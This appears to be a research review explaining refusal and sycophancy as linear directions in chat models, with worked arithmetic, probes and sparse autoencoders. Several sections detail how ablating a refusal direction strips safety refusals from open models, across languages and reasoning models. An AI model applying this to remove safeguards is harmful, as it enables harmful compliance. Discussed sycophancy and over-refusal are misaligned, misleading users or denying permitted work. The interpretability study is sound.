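# Refusal and sycophancy as linear directions in language models, and whether sparse autoencoders recover them

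## What does it mean for a behaviour to be a direction inside a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. A chat model is a language model trained further to hold conversations and follow instructions. As it runs, the model turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations. Everything it writes depends on these numbers, so researchers have studied them to learn why chat models behave as they do. For several behaviours, they have found a direction, which is a fixed pattern of change in the activations that accompanies the behaviour. Removing the pattern weakens the behaviour, and adding it produces the behaviour. Refusal (declining a request) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) are among the most studied. Other researchers have trained sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into many small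 components without using labels, and have looked for the same directions among those components.

### The two behaviours

A refusal is a reply that declines to do what the user asked. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, asked Meta's Llama-3 8B Instruct for an article accusing a US president of heroin addiction, and the model replied that it could not write content defaming a president or anyone else. To count refusals over many prompts, they searched the replies for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI". This search counts both harmful answers and gibberish as non-refusals, so they also used a second model to classify each reply as safe or unsafe. Developers want models to refuse some requests, but not harmless ones, which is called over-refusal.

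Sycophancy is harder to define. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits Sharma and colleagues with the popular definition of sycophancy as a tendency to give answers that fit the user's beliefs over truthful ones. In an example from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025), a user who believes that 18 − 12 = 5 asks what the model thinks, and the model replies that the user is brilliant and that the answer is 5. That reply contains two behaviours. Sycophantic agreement is repeating the user's false claim even though the model gives the right answer when asked neutrally. Sycophantic praise is exaggerated flattery, whether or not the user is right.

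The condition about the neutral question matters because a model that does not know a fact may agree with a false claim out of ignorance. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore kept only items that the model demonstrably knew, and *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) applies a similar filter. One can usually recognise a refusal from the reply alone, but not sycophantic agreement, because "Yes, that's right" is an honest reply when the claim is true.

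Some researchers want a wider definition of sycophancy. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) includes any affirmation of the user that compromises the model's independent judgement, even if the model says nothing false. It does not count warmth, politeness or genuine agreement on their own. The work on directions mostly uses the narrow definition, since answers to questions about sums or capital cities can be checked.

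Researchers also dispute whether sycophancy has much to do with the user's approval. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four commercial models factual questions along with an assertion that contradicted the model's own answer, and varied who made the assertion. Claude Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 21% of the time when it came from the user, and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When it came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%. In a separate test, telling the models that only a private grader would see their answers made little difference to how far a user's false belief shifted those answers. Shapira and colleagues conclude that this kind of sycophancy is a general tendency to update on whatever the prompt contains, with too much weight on unsupported claims. If they are right, a direction drawn from sycophantic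 replies may partly be a direction for accepting claims in the prompt.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a vector (an ordered list of numbers, several thousand long in the models at issue here). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that appears in many of these experiments, has 32. Every layer does two things at each token position:

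x̃ = x + attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

x(next layer) = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Attention copies in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP, a small neural network, processes each position separately. Each adds its output to the vector already at that position. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. An activation here means the value of the stream at one layer and one token position. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a probability for every possible next token.

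Directions are worth looking for because each layer adds its output to the stream. If an experimenter adds a vector at layer 12, it stays in the sum that every later layer takes as input, unless one of those layers cancels it.

Chat models receive a conversation formatted with a template. A marker opens the user's turn, the request follows, and further markers close that turn and open the assistant's. When the model processes those last few markers, it has already processed the whole request but has not generated any of the reply. Arditi and colleagues took their activations from these markers, reasoning that the model determines how to respond at this point.

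Experiments on sycophancy often read the activations at a different point from experiments on refusal. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, used prompts in which a geography professor states a belief that Bishkek is in Germany, followed by a prewritten reply that either agrees or names Kyrgyzstan. They recorded the model's activations on the tokens of the reply. A direction from such data describes the model partway through a sycophantic answer that someone else wrote, whereas the refusal measurements describe a model about to answer. The two are easy to confuse because both are called "the direction for" a behaviour.

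### Concepts as directions

Treating a behaviour as a direction is based on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of its activations, so that moving along the direction means more of the concept. The idea goes back to word vectors, where the step from "king" to "queen" roughly matched the step from "man" to "woman". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found two new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

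The strong form of the hypothesis, that networks represent every concept as a direction, is false. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for instance. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) notes that the effects of pushing along a straight line are less clear where the geometry curves like this. Lee and colleagues point out that the weak form, that some concepts are directions, can't be refuted, because any counterexample can be excluded from the "some". They propose that such a claim should name the model, the layer, the concept and the data.

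How a concept is defined can determine whether a linear classifier finds it in a model's activations. One experiment in their survey used a small network that had learned the board game Othello from records of moves. Linear classifiers applied to its activations identified whether a square held a black or a white piece with 62 to 75% accuracy. They reached 99% when identifying whether the piece belonged to the player to move or to the opponent. The network had encoded the board in these terms, which the researchers had not thought of at first.

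"Linear" can mean three things that people tend to confuse. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) lists them: a simple classifier can read a concept from a model's activations, adding a vector to them can change the output, and an activation is a sum of concept directions. Probes rely on the first, steering on the second, and sparse autoencoders on the third.

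### Finding a direction and changing it

The usual recipe needs two sets of examples, one with the behaviour and one without. For refusal these are harmful requests, which chat models mostly refuse, and harmless ones. The experimenter runs the model on both sets, records the activations at one layer and token position, averages each set, and subtracts:

r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

This is the difference-in-means direction. Every layer and position yields its own candidate, and Arditi and colleagues kept the one that performed best on a separate set of prompts. With r in hand, there are two standard interventions. Steering adds a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs:

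x′ = x + αr

A positive α should bring out more of the behaviour and a negative α less. Directional ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along r and leaves the rest alone. With r̂ for r scaled to length 1, and r̂ · x for the dot product (multiply matching entries and add up), it reads:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

Arditi and colleagues steered only at the layer r came from, but ablated r at every layer and every token so that the model could never write it back in. Such tests are meant to establish causation. If changing only this component changes a behaviour, the component helps cause that behaviour.

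Suppose, in a three-dimensional example, that two harmful prompts give the activations (4, 2, 0) and (2, 2, 2), and two harmless prompts give (1, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 1). The averages are (3, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 1), and their difference is r = (2, 1, 0). To ablate r from (3, 2, 1), we first divide the dot product of the two vectors, 8, by the squared length of r, 5, and find that the activation contains 1.6 copies of r. Subtracting 1.6 × (2, 1, 0) = (3.2, 1.6, 0) leaves (−0.2, 0.4, 1). The table gives the number of copies of r in each activation, its coordinate along r, and what remains after ablation.

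| Activation | Coordinate along r | After ablating r |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (4, 2, 0) | 2.0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| Harmful (2, 2, 2) | 1.2 | (−0.4, 0.8, 2) |
| Harmless (1, 2, 1) | 0.8 | (−0.6, 1.2, 1) |
| Harmless (1, 0, 1) | 0.4 | (0.2, −0.4, 1) |
| Harmful mean (3, 2, 1) | 1.6 | (−0.2, 0.4, 1) |
| Harmless mean (1, 1, 1) | 0.6 | (−0.2, 0.4, 1) |

The harmless prompts have coordinates of 0.4 and 0.8. Ablating a harmful prompt's activation moves its coordinate past this range to 0, where none of the four prompts lies. The result is therefore unlike a harmless prompt's activation, and the model may never produce it by itself. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, object for this reason to treating zero as "behaviour absent". They argue that typical activations often sit far from zero and that a network usually exhibits a behaviour to some degree.

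Their remedy is to remove the component along r and then add back the average amount found in harmless prompts. In the example, adding 0.6 × (2, 1, 0) to (−0.2, 0.4, 1) gives (1, 1, 1), which is the harmless mean. The general edit subtracts the existing component, restores the reference amount, and adds α copies of r. Ablation uses only the first of these steps, and steering uses only the last. In one RWKV model, which has an unusual recurrent design, ablation reduced the output to strings of numbers and fragments, while the corrected edit left it coherent. Many ordinary chat models still write coherently after plain ablation, but the RWKV result is a reason to check the output of any model that has stopped refusing.

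Steering has the opposite weakness, because subtracting r once moves every activation by the same amount. This moves the harmful mean to (1, 1, 1), as intended, but it also changes the coordinate of the harmless activation (1, 0, 1) from 0.4 to −0.6. How much of the behaviour remains therefore depends on the prompt as well as on α.

This arithmetic doesn't establish what r represents, because harmful and harmless prompts also differ in topic and tone, and the subtraction keeps every average difference between the two sets. Interpreting r is harder still because networks represent more concepts than the stream has dimensions, so the directions overlap, which is called superposition. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a direction from a limited set of contrasting examples can pick up other factors that happen to occur alongside the target.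 Arditi and colleagues use "refusal direction" to describe what the vector does, and they note that it might represent "harm" or "danger".

### A probe direction is something else

A linear probe is a classifier that scores an activation x by a weighted sum of its entries plus a constant, w · x + b. Training, usually by logistic regression, picks the weights that best separate the two classes. The weights w also form a vector, but this vector is not necessarily the direction of the concept.

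On the four toy activations, that would be a mistake. Logistic regression without a penalty on the weights converges to the separator with the widest margin between the classes, which here points along (1, 0, 1). It separates the classes perfectly, since both harmful activations score 4 and both harmless ones score 2. But its cosine similarity with r = (2, 1, 0), a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way, is only 0.63. The probe gives no weight to the second entry, where the class averages differ, and as much weight to the third as to the first, even though the class averages are identical in the third. The third entry helps the classifier by cancelling noise in the first. Among the harmful prompts, the first entry falls from 4 to 2 as the third rises from 0 to 2, so their sum stays at 4.

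Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, described this problem with logistic regression and tested its consequences. They had Llama-2 models label statements as true or false, then shifted the activations of false statements along either the mean-difference direction or the probe direction. They scored how far the model's verdict moved towards the one it gives for true statements, from 0 for no movement to 1 for the full distance. With directions learned from sentences about cities and tested on Spanish vocabulary, the mean difference scored 0.77 in the 13-billion-parameter model and the probe direction 0.13, although the two classified about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model the advantage nearly vanished, with scores of 0.58 and 0.55.

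There is also a theoretical argument for using the mean difference. EleutherAI, a research group, proved that neutralising it is necessary and sufficient to erase all linearly readable information about a two-way concept. Consistent with this, ablating r in the toy example sends both class averages to the same point, as the last two rows of the table show, whereas ablating (1, 0, 1) leaves them at (1, 2, −1) and (0, 1, 0), which a new probe could tell apart.

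Sycophancy fits this pattern less well. On Llama-3.1-8B, Bajwa and Poesio found that logistic regression detected deception and high-stakes situations best on unfamiliar data, while mean differences moved the model's judgements most. For sycophancy, however, a mean difference taken at the last token was the best detector, and a form of logistic regression that learns which tokens to attend to steered best. The most likely explanation is that the scripted replies shared nearly all their words and differed at the end, so averaging over the whole reply diluted the mean difference used for steering. Bajwa and Poesio did not try steering with the last-token version.

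### Sparse autoencoders

Everything so far starts from a behaviour that somebody has already named. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, starts from a large pile of activations and tries to rewrite each one as a sum of a few directions from a big dictionary that it learns along the way. It has two halves:

f(x) = σ(Ex + b) (the encoder)

x̂ = Df(x) + c (the decoder)

E and D are matrices of learned weights, b and c are learned constants, and σ is a function that sets most of its inputs to zero. Each entry of f(x) is the strength on this token of one latent, a unit of the dictionary. Each column of D is a latent's decoder direction, the vector it contributes to the reconstruction x̂ when it is active. There are many more latents than dimensions. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000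 latents for the smallest of the three Qwen3 chat models they studied.

Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × penalty on f(x)

A larger λ reduces the number of active latents but makes the reconstruction worse. The average number of active latents per token is called L0, and He and colleagues aimed for 80 or 160. Researchers hope that each latent will correspond to one recognisable concept because it is so rarely active.

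SAEs differ mainly in the activation function σ and the penalty. A ReLU SAE sets negative values to zero and penalises the sum of the strengths. A TopK SAE keeps the K largest values on each token and zeroes the others, which fixes the sparsity without a penalty. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent, passes values above it unchanged, and penalises the number of active latents.

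Every SAE variant reconstructs activations imperfectly, and the leftover, e = x − x̂, is the SAE error. This error can contain a large part of a single direction. Suppose an SAE rebuilds the earlier harmful mean, (3, 2, 1), from two active latents, one contributing (2.5, 0, 0) and the other (0, 0, 1). The reconstruction is (2.5, 0, 1) and the error is (0.5, 2, 0). The original has 1.6 copies of r, with 1.0 in the reconstruction and 0.6 in the error. Anyone who looked for refusal only among the latents would miss more than a third of it.

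Reconstruction errors are not small in practice either. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, report an average cosine similarity of 0.89 between original and reconstruction for an SAE on Google's Gemma-2-9B, and treat that as a faithful reconstruction. The size of the error also doesn't show how much the loss matters to the model. When He and colleagues allowed more latents to be active, the share of variance that the SAE captured barely changed, but the language model generally predicted text better when it ran on the reconstructions. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, add that a reconstruction holds strictly less information about a token than the original activation, so a classifier that works from latents starts at a disadvantage. How well SAEs reconstruct the refusal direction has to be measured, because the training objective doesn't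 target refusal and the Qwen3 SAEs were trained on educational web pages.

### Four claims to keep apart

"Refusal is a direction" can mean any of the following.

1. Reading: a linear probe can tell from the activations whether the behaviour, or whatever sets it off, is present.
2. Removal: ablating the direction stops the behaviour.
3. Addition: adding the direction produces the behaviour where it would not otherwise occur.
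4. Use: when nobody interferes, the model itself writes this direction into the residual stream and later layers act on it.

The easiest claim to show, and the one that implies the least, is that a behaviour can be read from a direction. Lee and colleagues distinguish forming a representation from using it, and Tiwari and colleagues give a case where the two differ. They took a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B and ranked SAE latents twice, by how closely they aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. Twelve latents appeared in the top hundred of both rankings. Ablating 16 latents that ranked high on both flipped 13% of the answers, while ablating 16 that ranked high only on alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and ablating 16 random ones flipped 1%. On statements not used for the ranking, the gap between the first two groups was narrower, at 12%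 against 8.5%. The latents that ranked high only on alignment therefore had some effect, but alignment with the probe was a poor guide to which latents drive the answer.

Removing a direction can give misleading results. The behaviour may vanish because the intervention has damaged the model, as in the RWKV network, or it may survive because the model also encodes the same information along another direction. A successful ablation shows that the behaviour depended on something along r, but not that r alone is enough to produce it, so researchers test that separately by adding r.

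The apparent effect of adding a direction depends heavily on what the experimenter measures. Bajwa and Poesio steered with each direction and measured both how the model judged a transcript written by someone else and how it behaved when writing its own reply. Adding the high-stakes direction at double strength to real conversations moved the judgement by more than the full gap between low-stakes and high-stakes examples, but the replies hardly changed, from 1.7 to 2.4 on a ten-point scale. For sycophancy, adding the mean difference at one strength pushed the replies on arithmetic questions to 9.4 out of 10, while the model's judgement of transcripts moved the opposite way. The coherence of the replies also fell to 4.2 at that strength, from 9.2 at half strength, so part of the jump in sycophancy may come from a degraded model repeating its prompt.

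Use is the hardest of the four to establish, because ablation and steering both put the model into states that an experimenter chose. Adding a vector can trigger refusal by reproducing the effect of a signal that the model normally carries some other way. Interventions that insert only activations the model produced by itself give better evidence. Marks and Tegmark, for example, ran a model on a true statement and a false one that differed by a single city name, then copied activations from one run into the other, one position and layer at a time. The model's true-or-false verdict shifted most when the copied activation came from a few places, including the end of the statement. This located the information, but only the separate steering experiment tied it to a direction.

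## What is the evidence that one direction controls refusal?

The main evidence comes from Arditi and colleagues, who tested 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a direction whose removal made the model answer harmful requests and whose addition made it refuse harmless ones. Other researchers have since repeated these tests in more languages, in models without chat training and in models that reason before they answer, with less uniform results.

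### Choosing the direction

For each model, Arditi and colleagues computed the mean differences from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, then used another 32 of each to choose among those differences. The harmful prompts came from public collections for testing safety training, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions.

They recorded activations at template markers, which are the same in every prompt, so the two averages can't differ because of the token at that position, as they could if one request ended in "bomb" and another in "cake". Attention still carries information about the request to the markers, but Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) argue in *COSMIC* that this position captures less of the prompt's subject than the request's own words would. With five markers and 32 layers, there are 160 candidate directions.

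To compare so many candidates cheaply, Arditi and colleagues looked only at the first token of the reply. They listed the tokens with which a model's refusals usually begin, such as "I" or "As", and added up the probability that the model assigns to them. If this total is P, the refusal score is

log(P / (1 − P))

which is 0 when P is one half and rises as a refusal becomes more likely.

A candidate had to raise this score when added to the model's activations on harmless prompts. Ablating it also had to leave the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts nearly unchanged, which excludes vectors that stop refusals by damaging the model. Arditi and colleagues excluded the last layers because a direction there might only stop the model from writing "I" or "As". From the remaining candidates, they kept the one whose ablation lowered the score most on harmful prompts.

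This procedure favours directions with large effects, so the final tests had to use new prompts. It also means that Arditi and colleagues showed only that each model has at least one direction with these effects. They describe their search as a set of heuristics that probably doesn't find the best direction.

### The two tests

Arditi and colleagues tested ablation on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. Llama-3 8B refused 95% of the requests without ablation and 1% with it, counting replies that contained stock refusal phrases as refusals. A safety classifier rated 97% of the replies safe without ablation and 15% with it. Refusal also fell steeply in the other 12 models.

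The addition test used 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca. The models normally refused almost none of these, but adding the direction made them refuse most. In one example, a model declined to list the health benefits of yoga.

The addition test also makes it less likely that ablation stopped refusals merely by damaging the model, because damage wouldn't explain why adding the same vector causes refusals. Arditi and colleagues also found some evidence in unedited activations. In Qwen 1.8B, nonsense strings that stop the model from refusing reduce the activation along the refusal direction.

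Anyone with access to a model's weights can make an equivalent change to them without retraining. Arditi and colleagues took this as a sign that the safety training of open models is brittle.

### Effects on other abilities

Arditi and colleagues checked for damage directly by testing the edited models on exam questions (MMLU), school science questions (ARC) and mathematical word problems (GSM8K). Nearly all the scores stayed within the margin of error.

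The exception was TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular falsehoods, where accuracy fell by between 1.0 and 5.9 points after ablation. Arditi and colleagues point out that some of its categories, such as conspiracies and stereotypes, are close to topics that chat models refuse to discuss. If this explains the drop, the models became less cautious but did not lose knowledge. The scores can't distinguish this explanation from another, that the direction carries something broader than refusal, such as a tendency to push back on a questionable premise.

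### Problems with counting refusals

These results depend on how one recognises a refusal, and the usual shortcuts can misclassify replies. Siu and colleagues note that a search for "I" as the first token would count "I can do that!" as a refusal and miss "Here's why I cannot help". Searching the whole reply for longer phrases avoids the first mistake but still misses refusals with unusual wording.

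*Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) tested two automatic methods of detecting refusals against 50 hand-labelled replies from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Phrase matching correctly labelled every compliant reply but only 36% of the refusals. A safety classifier correctly labelled 84% of the refusals and 88% of the compliant replies.

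Errors of this kind make ablation look more effective than it is, because every missed refusal counts as a success. The Llama-3 8B results suggest that this was a small problem before ablation, when 95% of the replies contained a stock phrase and 97% were safe. After ablation, only 1% contained a stock phrase but 15% were safe, so at least 14 of the 100 replies were safe without containing a stock phrase. These may have been refusals worded differently, evasions or nonsense. The harm-based score doesn't count them as successes, and it still rated the replies to 85% of the requests as unsafe after ablation.

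Refusal tokens also play a part in choosing the direction, so the choice might depend on one style of refusal. Siu and colleagues removed this dependence by comparing activations. For each candidate r, they computed

cos(harmless with r added, harmful) + cos(harmful with r ablated, harmless)

where each term is the cosine similarity between average activations. The score is high when adding r makes harmless prompts look like harmful ones inside the model, and ablating it does the reverse. They tested the method on eight Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and the directions it selected steered the models about as well as those chosen by refusal tokens. The refusal direction is therefore not just a product of searching for "I" and "As".

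### Other languages

Arditi and colleagues used English prompts. If their direction were specific to English refusals, it should have little effect in Thai. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested this by machine-translating the prompts into 13 other languages. They ablated the English direction while models answered 572 harmful requests in each language, translated the replies back into English, and used a classifier to determine whether the model had complied.

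Removing the English refusal direction sharply raised compliance with harmful requests in every language where the model normally refused. Removing a direction derived from German, Chinese or Thai worked too, raising compliance to nearly 90% or higher across the other languages. Adding the English direction had the opposite effect across languages, and Gemma-2-9B then complied with none of the harmful requests in most of them.

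The results for Yoruba were different. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of the harmful requests in English but 82.9% in Yoruba, so there was little refusal to remove in Yoruba. Adding the English refusal direction to Gemma-2-9B reduced compliance in Yoruba only from 58% to 28%.

Wang and colleagues suggest that models refuse less in some languages, even though the direction is shared, because harmful and harmless prompts lie closer together outside English. They measured this with the silhouette score, which is higher when points sit near their own group and far from the other. In Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 0.50 for English and 0.22 for German. But separation measured this way can't be the whole explanation, because the score was higher for Yoruba (0.32) than for German, even though the model complied with only 3.5% of the harmful requests in German. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) found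 in *Minionese* that in languages with less training data, a probe can often still detect harm in the activations, but the component along the English refusal direction is too small to trigger a refusal.

Yoruba was the only language Wang and colleagues tested that clearly had few resources for training models. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B and added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests the model complied with.

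| Direction ablated | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| Belarusian | 93.2 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
| Bashkir | 5.9 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 84.6 |
| Tajik | 33.2 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 92.0 |

Ablating the English direction raised compliance in every language tested, and ablating the Belarusian one did so in nearly every language. Ablating the Bashkir direction barely changed compliance in English and lowered it in Bashkir. Ivanova concludes that directions from Bashkir and Tajik fail to change refusal reliably in any language. That seems too strong for Tajik, since ablating its direction raised compliance with Belarusian requests from 25% to 72%.

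The recipe is likely to produce weak directions in these languages because it depends on the model refusing the harmful prompts. If the model answers about nine in ten of them, the mean difference mostly compares two sets of prompts that the model answers, and the difference may have little to do with refusal. The failure is therefore better evidence of a limitation in the recipe than of a different mechanism in these languages. When Ivanova added the English direction, compliance fell from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik, so the model can refuse in both languages, although it rarely refuses these requests otherwise. The translations add uncertainty, because Ivanova, who has no native command of any of the three languages, checked them through knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi.

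### Models without chat training

Arditi and colleagues wrote that refusal develops only during the further training that turns a base model into a chat model. But they also found that harmful and harmless prompts already differ in base models along the direction taken from the chat version. This suggested that chat training connects an existing representation to refusal.

*Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) found that base models also refuse harmful requests. On 100 harmful requests, three base models refused 48% on average, against 90% for their chat versions. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests. In the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, adding the refusal direction produced more refusals and ablating it nearly eliminated them, even when the direction came from the chat model. For these two models, chat training seems to have strengthened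 a mechanism that the base model already had.

Both models appeared after ChatGPT, so their training text may be contaminated with ChatGPT's refusals. Because developers also filter that text and sometimes add synthetic instructions, a modern "base" model may have seen a good deal of assistant-like material. Kissane and colleagues therefore included LLaMA 1 7B, whose web data predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

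LLaMA 1 also refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, unlike the long moral explanations of its chat version, Vicuna. Steering with the base model's own direction often produced what Kissane and colleagues call "incompetent refusals", in which the model responds that it doesn't understand or can't help. Ablation didn't work on the base model at all. In Vicuna, it worked with the direction from Vicuna's activations but not with the one from LLaMA 1.

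So the single-direction result fails in LLaMA 1, which of the three base models was the least likely to have seen a chatbot's refusals. A clean refusal direction could therefore come from learning to imitate chatbots, whether in chat training or before it. But LLaMA 1 was also a weaker model that sometimes just repeated the instruction, and one model is not enough to tell which explanation is right. The exact refusal rates are also weak evidence, because small changes to the prompt can shift a base model's behaviour considerably.

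### Models that reason before answering

The models in Arditi and colleagues' study began their replies immediately after the template markers. Many newer models first write a chain of thought, which is reasoning that can run to many sentences, and a refusal could be determined at any point in it.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied four reasoning models, including Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They sampled five chains of thought for each prompt and five answers for each chain. Answers from the same chain agreed with each other much more than answers from different chains, so whether the model would refuse was often not settled before it began to reason. On prompts where the outcome depended heavily on the chain, the chain's first sentence was often enough to determine whether DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B would refuse.

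They then built refusal directions from prompts the models consistently refused and prompts the models consistently answered. This contrast matches refusal more closely than the usual one between harmful and harmless requests. On 487 harmful and borderline test prompts, ablating these directions still reduced the share that met their criterion for refusal from 93.4% to 3.5% in GPT-OSS-20B and from 60.0% to 7.5% in Qwen3-8B.

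The effect was weaker on 24 prompts that all four models always refused, where the same directions gave these two models average scores of only about 0.5 on a scale from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). Ablation also did more damage than in the older chat models. Scores on difficult mathematics, science and reasoning benchmarks typically fell by 5 to 30% of their original value, and ablating one version of the direction left 40% of GPT-OSS-20B's outputs unfinished, some stuck in loops. Long reasoning may be more fragile because an early error can affect everything after it, but Yamaguchi and colleagues instead think that refusal is harder to separate from general ability in these models. Directions from the end of the prompt and from the chain of thought also had low cosine similarity, which fits other findings that several distinct directions can influence refusal.

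Yang and colleagues separated the effect of the written chain of thought from that of the activations. They steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B away from refusal on 100 harmful requests, all of which it had refused without steering. When they kept the original chain of thought and let the model rewrite only its answer, it complied with 39% of the requests. When they removed the chain of thought, it complied with 70%, and when the model wrote a new one under steering, it complied with 94%. When they turned steering off but kept the chain of thought written under steering, the model still complied with 48%.

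The last result is the most informative, because the reasoning text changed the outcome for nearly half of the requests even though nobody was editing the activations by then. The direction therefore acts partly by changing the reasoning the model writes. The rise from 39% to 70% is harder to interpret, because Yang and colleagues' comparison doesn't include an unsteered run without a chain of thought. The model might refuse less often whenever it skips its reasoning, even without steering.

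## Is refusal one direction or several?

Arditi and colleagues showed that each model they studied has at least one direction that controls refusal, but they did not show that there is only one. Researchers using other search methods have since found many more directions with similar effects. Some of these may control refusal independently, while others may overlap with the original direction or affect refusal through it.

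### Searching by gradient descent

A mean difference depends on which prompts the experimenter compares. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, started instead from the effects that a refusal direction should have. They took a random vector r, measured how far it was from having those effects, and improved it step by step with gradient descent, the method that also trains neural networks. The model itself stayed unchanged. They minimised a weighted sum of three losses:

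loss = λ₁ × (ablation loss) + λ₂ × (addition loss) + λ₃ × (retain loss)

The ablation loss is low when the model answers harmful requests with r ablated. The addition loss is low when adding r makes the model refuse harmless requests. The retain loss measures how much ablating r changes the model's output on harmless requests, so it penalises vectors whose ablation damages other abilities. Arditi and colleagues used similar criteria to choose among existing vectors, whereas this method optimises the vector to meet them.

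In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, ablating the optimised direction stopped refusals about as well as ablating the mean difference, and adding it caused refusals more reliably. Ablating the optimised direction also reduced accuracy less on TruthfulQA, the benchmark on which Arditi and colleagues had seen accuracy drop. Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 without ablation, 52.8 after ablation of the mean difference, and 56.7 after ablation of the optimised direction. Across seven models, accuracy fell by 3.0 to 8.3 points after ablation of the mean difference, and by 1.8 to 4.4 after ablation of the optimised direction. So the mean difference probably includes something that isn't necessary for refusal. But every model still lost some accuracy when the optimised direction was ablated, so refusal may also overlap with whatever makes a model reject popular falsehoods.

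### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of directions. They trained N perpendicular vectors b₁, …, b_N of length 1 so that every combination with non-negative weights would control refusal:

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0

These combinations form a cone. With two perpendicular vectors, the cone is the quarter-plane between them. The weights can't be negative because reversing a vector that promotes refusal should make it work against refusal.

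To test a cone, they sampled 256 directions from it and ablated them one at a time. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, but as the number of dimensions grew, the weakest sampled directions became much less effective. This happened sooner in small models. In Gemma 2 2B, performance fell sharply beyond four dimensions. Larger models may have more room for such directions because their activations have more entries, with 5,120 in Qwen2.5 14B and 1,536 in the 1.5B version.

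A cone could exist even if refusal depended on a single vector. Suppose this vector, c, is in the middle of the cone, at the same angle to every edge. Its cosine similarity with each edge is then 1/√N, and ablating one edge from an activation that lies along c removes 1/N of its component along c, which is half in two dimensions and a fifth in five. If losing half is enough to prevent a refusal, the edges of a two-dimensional cone would pass the test even though only c matters. The effect would also weaken as N grew, as it did in the experiments.

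Some evidence suggests that the directions in a cone do different things. For each prompt, Wollschläger and colleagues tried several directions from Gemma 2 2B's four-dimensional cone and kept the one that worked best. This stopped more refusals than randomly sampling the same number of replies with a single direction. The advantage disappeared with many attempts, when chance alone produced enough successes.

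### Why perpendicular directions can still interact

One direction can depend on another even if the two are perpendicular. If r · v = 0, ablating v leaves the component along r unchanged at that layer, but it can change how much of r later layers write. Suppose an activation is 2v, and the next layer adds r times the coefficient of v. The result is normally 2v + 2r, but if an experimenter ablates v first, the next layer adds no r.

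Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of interaction in real models. They trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the mean difference, and ablating either direction reduced the other's presence in later layers. Ablating the new direction might therefore stop refusals partly by suppressing the old one.

They proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating either one does not change the cosine similarity between the activations and the other at any layer. When they added a penalty for breaking this condition, they still found several directions that barely affected the mean difference or one another, and ablating any of these stopped more refusals than ablating a random vector. The directions tended to get weaker as the search went on, either because the constraints became harder to satisfy or because the models contain only a few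 such directions.

The strongest evidence that refusal depends on more than one signal comes from removing several of these directions at once, which would add little if they were all versions of the same signal. In Gemma 2 2B, removing each additional direction stopped more refusals, and removing four or more together stopped more than removing the mean difference did. Removing several mean differences taken from different layers brought no such gain.

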